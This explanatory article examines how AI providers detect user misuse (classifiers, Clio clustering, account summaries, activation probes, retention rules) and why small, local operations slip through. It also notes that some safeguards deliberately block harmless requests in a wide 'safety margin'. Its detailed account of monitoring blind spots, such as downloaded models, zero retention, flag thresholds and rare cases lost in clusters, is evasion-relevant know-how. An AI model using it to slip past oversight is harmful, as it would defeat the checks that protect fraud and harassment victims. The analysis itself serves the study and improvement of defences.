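# Small, Local Misuse of AI and the Limits of Centralized Monitoring

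## What is centralized misuse monitoring, and what counts as small, local misuse?

Companies that serve AI models over the internet, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), monitor the traffic of all their users to detect misuse and cut off users who break the rules. This is called centralized misuse monitoring. The same systems have to catch both a spy agency's hacking campaign and a man who wants help threatening his neighbour. These cases differ enormously in salience, which is how much a case stands out to a monitor or reviewer because of its volume, severity, novelty or publicity.

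Much of what the public knows about the misuse of AI comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it found and stopped. These reports tend to cover striking cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, covers the most notable and novel activity the company had identified, cases that "aren't typical misuse". Such reports don't show whether central monitoring misses misuse that is small, slow, or confined to one town, community or victim, or how anyone could know.

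### From a request to a ban

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot to write a letter that looks as if it came from his town's water company. The letter tells customers they owe a reconnection fee and must pay it into a certain account. He plans to mail it to thirty pensioners.

The model itself may stop him, because companies train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable a violent attack, while still answering factual, historical or educational questions and leaving out operational detail where necessary. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists attempts to create fraudulent content among the things Claude learns to recognize. But real utilities also send letters about unpaid bills, and the model has little information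 beyond what the man types, so it may write the letter.

Meanwhile, automated systems examine the conversation, mainly using classifiers, which are models that score a message, conversation or account for signs of a policy violation. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude at once as classifiers, each looking for one kind of harm. OpenAI also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can immediately add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or getting in the way of harmless users, so routine requests, such as a letter about a water bill, won't each get a slow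 and careful review.

The next stage covers the whole account. For some uses, including potentially harmful cyber activity, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together to catch behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic's examples are automated influence operations and "other large-scale misuses". At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation along with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal without capturing the intent behind it. The reviewers can find a violation, escalate the case, or dismiss or deprioritize it as low risk.

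Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own monitoring there. It is unusually open about what raises an account's score. An account is more likely to score high if harmful content appears often and is severe. Microsoft also looks for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to break through the model's safeguards. The man with the water letter would score low because he made only one request, in polite language.

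Some cases go on to investigators. Anthropic's threat intelligence team compares signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical usage, and checks its own data against outside reports. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from intelligence partners and open sources as well as the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, so an investigation can begin with an account that no classifier has flagged. An outside lead may be the pensioners' best hope, but a victim would have to complain, and somebody would then have to suspect that an AI model wrote the letter and work out which company to tell.

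When a company decides that a user broke a serious rule, it bans the account. OpenAI aims to do so immediately, and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. Users can appeal. For lesser violations, Anthropic may issue only a warning.

The last step is sharing what the monitoring finds. Anthropic uses its findings to improve its classifiers and policies and, when relevant, shares them with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public. The partners OpenAI (2025) lists include two industry bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the center in the second half of 2025. Companies refer cases to the police only under separate rules, which at OpenAI require an imminent and credible risk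 of harm to others.

### What the company can read

All this assumes that the company can read the conversation, which it can for ordinary subscribers. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the company does not store their prompts and outputs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the company already retains consumers' prompts and Claude's responses. A lone fraudster with a personal subscription is therefore using the type of account whose conversations are easiest for the company to read.

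Businesses mostly use the models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Zero data retention keeps the customer's content out of the logs, but automated checks still run as each request passes through. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even for these customers and, according to its *API and data retention*, may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. Under zero data retention, the provider cannot later review an unflagged conversation or compare one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for such customers evaluate each interaction individually.

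Both companies moved to narrow this gap in 2026. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, with exceptions for some eligible customers. It reasons that classifiers can detect espionage or data extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Many regulated businesses found retention hard to accept, so Anthropic developed an arrangement that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic there and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. For these customers, the person who reads a suspicious conversation therefore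 works for the customer. That person probably understands the business better than a reviewer at an AI company would, but can't see what happens at other businesses.

Access through a cloud provider changes who holds the data, and the rules vary by route:

- On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data, according to Anthropic. On several other routes, including Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic does.
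- For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft looks for "recurring content and/or behaviors", and approved customers can opt out of storage and human review. Microsoft concedes that detection may then be less accurate.
- For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. Customers who have a Google Cloud Master Agreement, instead of the standard online terms, are exempt by default.
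- For the advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models that it resells, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless the model's maker has approved a customer for zero data retention. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there, customers must share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

A person who uses the same model by two routes may thus leave half of the evidence with each of two companies.

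Misuse is also harder to trace to one person when it happens through an app built on a model. The AI company deals with one customer, the app's builder, who may have thousands of users. Microsoft runs its abuse monitoring at the level of the customer's "resource", roughly one installation of the service, and analyzes individual users separately only if the customer sends an identifier for each. Anthropic similarly tells app builders that it can pinpoint violations more precisely if they pass on user IDs. Without an ID, one abusive user's few requests are mixed in with everyone else's. Stolen API keys cause similar confusion. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker used a key stolen from a business for roughly three weeks.

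A company cannot see how people use models they download. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at home. The developer then has no account to ban and no traffic to score with a classifier. The model's trained refusals are the only safeguard included in the download, and whoever runs the model can alter them.

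### Small operations and local targets

Misuse is small when one person or a few people carry it out, with few accounts and little traffic. It is local when its victim or audience is confined to one place, language, community or person, whatever the size of the operation. The examples below are invented.

| | Local target | Wide target |
|---|---|---|
| **Small operation** | One man mails fake water-company letters to thirty pensioners in his town. | One woman runs a fake ticket shop that takes orders from anywhere. |
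| **Large operation** | A firm with two hundred accounts fills one city's online forums with invented residents before a mayoral election. | A fraud ring with hundreds of accounts runs romance scams in twenty countries. |

The size of an operation determines how much evidence it leaves in the AI company's traffic. The firm working on the mayoral election sends thousands of requests, which are no harder to count because of the city's size. Locality matters more for whether anyone can recognize the harm. To recognize the water letter as a fraud, it helps to know that the town's water company charges no reconnection fee. People in the town may know this, but a reviewer in San Francisco will not. The ticket seller's operation is as small as the letter-writer's, but her victims complain to banks and police forces in several countries, and each complaint is another chance for the AI company to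 hear about it.

When a company exposes a network of accounts aimed at one small country, it shows that it can find misuse with a local target, but it shows little about whether it can find small operations.

A hundred accounts that each do a little harm may belong to a hundred unconnected people or to a single group that has split up its work. The second case is a coordinated campaign, in which a group runs several accounts for one purpose. The parts of a campaign have a common source, so investigators can look for what they share, however finely the work is divided. Anthropic did this with suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates seemed separate and used their own tools, but Anthropic treated them as one operation after analyzing their approaches and objectives.

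No comparable method works against a hundred strangers in a hundred towns who have each thought of the water letter, because catching one doesn't help an investigator find the next. Sorting conversations by topic might show that fake utility letters have become common, but stopping a particular writer requires evidence from his own conversation or account.

The new retention rules mostly help detect misuse campaigns that are split up. Anthropic defends storing data by saying that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts, so detection has to correlate data across both. The rules help less with a lone user, although OpenAI says it also looks for warning signs that build up over one person's long conversation or over several conversations. Much depends on whether that person comes back, since someone who needs a single letter leaves no pattern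 to find.

### Hits, mistakes and misses

A detector's recall is the share of actual misuse that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual misuse. The base rate is the share of all examined traffic that is misuse.

Anthropic describes tuning classifiers to avoid both false positives, where they fire on content outside their scope, and false negatives, where they miss content inside it. These goals conflict, because a more sensitive setting generally catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. If the base rate of misuse is very low, even a low false positive rate gives reviewers many mistaken flags, which can easily outnumber the real cases. A detector with good recall and a low false positive rate can therefore still have poor precision.

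A company can estimate precision by having people read a sample of what it flagged. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it requires knowing about the misuse that nobody flagged. For example, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans on appeal. These figures give some idea of how often it admits to banning the wrong person, but they can't show how many people it should have banned and didn't, because only banned users appeal.

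The man with the water letter could get away with it in three ways. The company may never see his request, because he ran a downloaded model or because another firm holds the data. The classifiers may check the request but not flag it, since it looks like an ordinary bill. Or a classifier may flag it and nobody acts, which can happen without anyone making a mistake. Microsoft says only that flagged material "might be sampled" for review, and a reviewer at OpenAI may reasonably handle a threat to shoot someone before a rude letter about a water bill. Zero data retention falls between the first two cases, because an automated system checks the request once and, if it raises no flag, no one can look at the request again.

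Each kind of miss needs a different remedy. A better classifier does not help with traffic that never reaches the company, and longer retention does not help if no one has time to read the flags. When developers measure recall by testing a classifier on known examples, they learn how often it misses misuse in the requests it is given. The figure does not account for requests that went elsewhere or flags that nobody opened.

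## Why is a large, repeated campaign easier to find?

A classifier that misses nearly every request can still catch a large operation, because a large operation gives it many more chances. Suppose some kind of misuse looks so ordinary that a classifier flags only 2% of the conversations involved (an invented figure). The probability that it misses all *n* conversations of an operation is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 9.6% for an operation of 5 conversations, about 64% for 50, and above 99.99% for 500.

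A hundred unrelated operations of 5 conversations each produce the same traffic as the operation of 500, and the classifier flags ten conversations on average in either case. In the large operation, all ten flags lead to the same people, and investigators need only one of them to start looking for the rest. Among the small operations, the flags are spread across nine or ten, and the other ninety or so continue undetected. With the same 2% recall per conversation, the classifier therefore finds the large operation almost every time but only about a tenth of the small ones. A recall figure is of little use for judging small operations unless it is clear whether it counts conversations or operations.

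The gap widens if reviewers don't open every flag, which is reasonable because many flags are mistakes. If review starts only after three flags, the operation of 5 conversations has a 0.008% chance of reaching a reviewer, the operation of 50 about 8%, and the operation of 500 still 99.7%. Waiting for more flags barely lowers the large operation's chance of being reviewed, but it cuts the small one's more than a thousandfold. Even with a hundred small operations, the chance that any of them gets a review is below 1%.

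These calculations assume that the company knows which conversations belong together. If a group divides its 500 conversations evenly among a hundred accounts, each account looks just like one of the hundred strangers until investigators find what the accounts share.

### When flags come in bunches

The calculations also assume that a flag on one conversation doesn't change the chance of a flag on the next. This is unrealistic because the conversations in one operation tend to be alike, so a classifier that misses one will probably miss its near-copies.

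Some evidence suggests that classifiers catch some kinds of content more reliably than others. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a Claude model rate how concerning individual conversations were, grouped the conversations by topic, and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's ordinary classifiers. The two broadly agreed (the correlation across groups was 0.71), but the classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group requesting novels with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The chance of a flag therefore depends partly on the kind of content an operation produces, and repeating the content doesn't change that.

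In a second invented case, the classifier flags 10% of conversations in one operation out of five and none in the other four, because it doesn't recognize their content. The average across the five operations is still 2%.

| Conversations in the operation | At least one flag, independent | At least three flags, independent | At least one flag, bunched | At least three flags, bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
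| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% | 8.2% | 0.17% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 20% | 20% |

Bunching limits the large operation's chance of detection to 20%, however much traffic it sends, because the classifier misses all of that traffic four times out of five. The small operation's chance of a single flag hardly changes, and its chance of three flags rises about twentyfold but stays below one in five hundred. The gap in detection between large and small operations therefore narrows, mostly because large ones become harder to catch.

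Volume alone doesn't explain why large campaigns are easier to find. If a check mistakenly passes a harmless-looking prompt once, it may pass the same prompt 500 times. But 500 near-copies of a prompt are unusual, so a tool that compares conversations can pick them out even if it can't identify what is wrong with them.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic published such a tool in December 2024 under the name Clio, and in August 2026 renamed it Anthropic Insights. It starts from a sample of conversations, which staff can narrow beforehand to a subject of interest, and then proceeds in five steps:

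1. A Claude model reads each conversation and summarizes what the user wanted. Clio also records simpler attributes, such as the language and the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters, by assigning each one to the nearest of *k* centres. Staff set *k* according to the size of the sample, and it can run to many thousands.
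3. Claude reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down.
5. Analysts browse the clusters as a map or a tree, which they can colour by size, growth or classifier scores. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorized reviewers open the conversations behind it. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically on the strength of Clio's output.

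An example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, illustrates how much detail survives summarizing and clustering. A user asked for a caption for a video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" The summary mentions digital marketing for small businesses but omits the word "local". The most specific cluster covers social media captions on diverse topics, and the broadest covers digital marketing in general.

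The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the summaries.

### What Clio found

The paper describes three kinds of abuse that Clio revealed. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter public overview of the tool, dates the discovery to late September 2024 and describes a network of automated accounts producing spam. The violation was the coordination between accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, so even a perfect classifier that judged one conversation at a time would have flagged none of them.

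In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. This content broke the rules, but according to a footnote in the paper, Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. Someone who wrote the same role-play once, alone, would normally have kept their account, so this practice resembles the three-flag rule above.

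The remaining case began when several accounts produced a large amount of traffic that suggested policy violations. Anthropic investigated and found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission.

Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a simple search for matching text, but Clio caught them because it compares meanings. This is good evidence that grouping finds things that scoring misses, at least when there is a lot to group. The paper calls the clusters in the spam and role-play cases "large", and the resellers stood out because of their traffic. The paper doesn't report the smallest operation Clio has found.

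### Why rare misuse stays hidden

According to the Clio paper, Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

Privacy rules don't explain why large campaigns are easier to find, because Anthropic drops its minimum cluster size when it looks for misuse. When it uses Clio for research, it discards every cluster with too few accounts or conversations, so that nobody can recognize an individual in the results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* refers to a "different version" for safety work, whose results staff can trace to individual accounts. The paper confirms that the safety runs omit both the minimum sizes and the final check that removes clusters containing private information, so a safety analyst could in principle see a cluster of two conversations.

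Clustering is the obstacle because k-means puts every conversation into some cluster, however poor the match. The request for a fake water-company letter would probably join the honest requests for letters about unpaid bills, and Claude would write a title that suits the honest majority. The paper's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. Five fraudulent requests among 95 honest ones would barely affect the title, and an analyst would have no reason to open a cluster called something like "draft billing correspondence". The paper acknowledges that Clio may group rare topics badly, and that a broad label can hide what is inside a mixed cluster.

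Sampling makes small operations even harder to find. If a run draws one conversation in a hundred (another invented figure), it has about a 5% chance of including anything from an operation of 5 conversations. From an operation of 500, it will include five on average and at least one more than 99% of the time. Repetition therefore makes an operation both more likely to enter the sample and more likely to stand out within it.

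Anthropic's accuracy tests don't show how likely Clio is to miss rare misuse. Clio assigned conversations to the right broad topic 94% of the time in a set of 19,476 invented ordinary conversations, and 84% of the time in a similar set about harmful subjects. But the ordinary set had 20 topics and the harmful one 18, so each topic averaged roughly a thousand conversations. A test of rare misuse would have to plant three or four conversations in a large sample and check whether an analyst noticed them.

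There are two ways around the problem, both with limits. One is to search a narrower set of conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. A few conversations make up a larger share of a narrow sample, and some clusters led to closer review and to removals, mostly of people doing ordinary campaign work that the rules forbade. But staff have to choose the subject first, which gives up some of Clio's main advantage, that nobody needs to know in advance what to look for. A reconnection fee in one town is a much less obvious subject to choose than an election, and Clio does not support analysis by geography, so an analyst can't ask for what is unusual in a particular place.

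Clio can also reveal small operations when many strangers have the same idea, because it groups similar conversations whether or not the people behind them have ever met. If a hundred unrelated people each hold five conversations about fake utility letters, the 500 conversations could form a cluster as large as a campaign's. This is an advantage over counting flags, and it makes small operations of a common type easier to find than the first calculation suggests. The search-engine spammers used similar prompts on a single topic, which hardly anyone else was likely to write. The letter-writers, however, would share their cluster with people who have honest reasons to write about bills. Clustering works best when the harmful purpose is clear from the request, and even then only if enough people make that request.

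Minimum cluster sizes do affect detection, though indirectly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. When such research turns up rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety staff. Those results already exclude small clusters, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the minimums will rise substantially in future studies. The research also deliberately leaves out local detail. The appendix lists learning something sensitive about one recognizable local congregation as a privacy harm, and the original paper counts information that identifies a village of 100 people as private. These protections for the public are sensible, but they also mean that such research, whether by Anthropic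 or by outsiders, will rarely reveal misuse confined to one community.

### Tools since Clio

Much of the monitoring Anthropic has added since 2024 targets operations far larger than the spammers found with Clio. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. They made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It would look harmless in any single account, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, and for one of the companies it also noticed shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It has since built tools to detect coordinated activity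 across large numbers of accounts.

Those clues can be noticed without understanding the harm, and the same is true of a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic exposed in September 2026. The apps used Claude to pose as human matches and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. But the operators got access through resellers with large stocks of accounts, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often shut such accounts down. Acquiring thousands of accounts usually involves false identities or stolen cards, which leave traces whatever the accounts are used for. A person who misuses one ordinary subscription in his own name doesn't leave these traces.

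A campaign that is easy to find can still take time to stop. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

OpenAI has published less about how it groups conversations. Its public tally counts networks, and it had disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Private Safety Processing, its new monitoring for business customers with zero data retention, identifies patterns across related interactions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. How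 much this helps with small operations depends on which interactions the system treats as related. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI also uses reasoning models to search real conversations for problems nobody has anticipated, but this method looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users.

Google's closest equivalent to Clio is Urania, and its privacy protection does hide rare cases. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same if any one record were missing. The system adds random noise when it forms clusters and when it counts the keywords in each, and a model then writes the summary from the most frequent keywords. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in such systems, the full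 version also adds noise to the cluster sizes and removes small clusters. By design, no single conversation can noticeably change the output, so a lone case of misuse can't show up. That is acceptable in a tool meant for studying ordinary use. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google applied it to requests for AI-generated images to learn what people ask for in aggregate.

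Anthropic's practice of summarizing interactions and then analyzing the summaries together is the best prospect for finding small operations, because it usually groups the summaries by user instead of by topic. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how this works when Claude operates a computer. Each summary is short enough that hundreds of them, usually all from one user, fit into a single prompt. A model reads them, assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions, so that a human reviewer can check the conclusion against the originals.

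This system catches misuse such as click farms, where a single click on an advertisement is innocent but thousands together amount to fraud. It can also detect misuse without many similar users or a predefined list of harms. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover them. Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved. Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for the reports on whole users, which are harder to check because they involve more inference.

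Summarizing each account instead of clustering conversations matters a great deal for detecting a small operation. If a stalker returned to the same account thirty times, Clio would scatter his requests across thirty clusters or put them all in one large, innocent-looking cluster. A summary of his account would show all thirty requests together, even if few other people behaved as he did. It would not help in the same way with the man who needs only one water letter, because he has no other requests to combine with it.

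## Can a small operation be caught from single conversations or accounts?

The man who needs one water letter gives the company only one conversation in which to catch him, but in principle that is enough. A detector that scores each conversation separately treats a lone request the same as the first of 500, so repetition matters much less once recall per conversation is high. With 90% recall, the detector would usually flag even an operation that consists of one conversation.

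But the same detector also reads everyone else's conversations, and nearly all of those are harmless.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a company handles 100 million conversations, 1,000 of which are misuse, and that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 900 real cases and about 100,000 of the other 99,999,000 conversations. Of roughly 100,900 flags, 900 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to check about 112 flags to find one real case, and checking all the flags at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours.

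In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. Increasing recall to 100% would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. To reach 50% precision, the detector could make no more than 900 false flags, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, which is over a hundred times lower than the one assumed.

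Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse, instead of one in 100,000, the same detector would have a precision of about 47%. A classifier for a rare violation can therefore be nearly useless even if it is as accurate as one that works well for a common violation.

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons give some idea of the flag rates that companies achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new system on real traffic, without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. At the lower rate, 100 million conversations would still produce 50,000 flags. Even if those included all 1,000 cases of misuse, only 2% of the flags would be correct.

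The system's first stage is a fast detector that reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second stage, a slower, more accurate detector. The system can tolerate many false flags at the first stage because they only lead to a second check. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If that stage then wrongly flagged 0.5% of what it received, the overall false positive rate would be about 0.05%. But the second stage can't catch misuse that the first misses, such as a harmful request that looks ordinary. If each stage caught 95% of misuse and their errors were independent, the two together would catch about 90%.

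Anthropic built these classifiers to block answers, so nobody has to read 50,000 flags. A wrong block delays and frustrates a harmless user. SC Media reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed over 30 complaints in April 2026 about flags on seemingly harmless content. Users also reported flags on cybersecurity teaching material and structural biology work. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. It also blocks harmless and low-risk requests that fall within a "safety margin" around dangerous ones, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

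Blocking a wide margin of requests around the harmful ones seems reasonable for weapons, but doing the same for letters about unpaid bills would block a great many honest people to prevent a much smaller harm. A company also needs far better precision to ban someone or report him to the police than to only withhold an answer.

### A search through 133 million exchanges

One real search on this scale produced very few flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers failed to run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from that period and flag harmful biological content.

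The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from people testing the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

That is about nine flags per million exchanges, or 0.0009%, the same as the false positive rate that the calculation above requires for a precision of 50%. A transcript can contain several exchanges, so the rate per transcript was higher. Flag rates this low are evidently possible, at least for a subject as distinctive as biological weapons. But the reported figures don't include recall, and a model could also flag very few exchanges by missing most of the misuse.

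Developers can afford to have a capable language model read everything once, after an incident. Doing it all the time could double the cost of serving the model, so they have looked for cheaper methods.

### Activation probes

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The probes needed virtually no extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

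Google has deployed probes on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe scores every token in a prompt and combines the scores into one. A probe that simply averaged the scores missed 99% of attacks when a short harmful request was placed in a very long prompt, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. The probe the team selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and it missed 3%. This is encouraging for catching small operations, because one harmful passage can trigger the probe however much harmless material surrounds it.

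The selected probe missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, although the team had chosen the threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. Kramár and colleagues also let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

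In November 2026, Reflection AI, the developer of a model called Beam, published another probe for cyber misuse in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The probe carries a running state from token to token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The team trained it on over a million labelled "chunks", each one a request, action or explanation within a longer session. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

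The gap almost closes when a monitor only has to flag a harmful session once. The probe flags 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flags 92.6%. This comparison is more useful for finding a small operation, since one flag anywhere in the session can start a review. Catching each harmful chunk matters more for stopping the model mid-answer.

At a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%, so the probe's advantage is larger when false alarms have to be rare. But Kimi K3 did better when Alfano and colleagues tested both on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At the looser setting, Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03% of these sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%. Kimi K3 scored each session as a whole, though, while the probe monitored every token.

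The table below applies some of these results to the illustrative traffic, in which one conversation in 100,000 is misuse. The precision figures are rough because each row combines recall from one dataset with false alarms from another.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemini probe, Kramár and colleagues | 91.4% of short attacks | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | 0.13% |
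| Beam probe at the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues | 94.1% of harmful sessions | 0.56% of coding sessions | 0.17% |
| Beam probe at the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues | 80.2% of harmful sessions | 0.09% of coding sessions | 0.9% |

The stricter setting lowers recall by 14 percentage points but makes precision about five times as high. A company with few reviewers would probably choose it, but some of the additional cases it misses will be small ones.

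### What benchmark scores leave out

Misuse is usually far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Many scored well. On one of the benchmark's two tracks, a monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95, meaning it would rate a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one 95% of the time. It flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

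In the main set on that track, 582 of the 1,165 transcripts are harmful, so a monitor with these rates would have a precision of about 90%. In traffic where one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, the same monitor would produce about 10,600 flags for every real case. Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the share of harmful transcripts for this reason, but their limit of 10% is still far too high for monitoring all of a company's traffic.

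A benchmark can also be too small to show that a detector is good enough. At the stricter setting, Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 0.12%. By the same calculation, a developer would need more than 400,000 harmless sessions with no false flags to show that the rate was below 0.0009%.

Performance can also fall on more realistic data. At its stricter setting, Reflection AI's probe caught 92% of harmful sessions from the company's synthetic test campaign but only 73% of those from deployment data. An AI judge labeled the test data, and Alfano and colleagues excluded chunks from the scoring when the judge's reasoning could have led to either verdict. The test therefore likely leaves out ambiguous requests, and misuse that looks like ordinary work is often ambiguous. This probe and Google's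 also cover only cyber misuse, so their recall is a poor guide to how well a company would detect fraudulent letters or harassment.

The Oxford benchmark also measures timing. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the user's goal. On the track described above, the monitors that judged the agent's actions did this in only 33–50% of harmful transcripts. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, and a reviewer may reasonably dismiss such a flag. A large campaign will produce later flags that correct the mistake, but a small operation may produce no others. A late flag is also less useful against a small operation, because it can still interrupt the rest of a campaign but can't prevent a harm that took one session.

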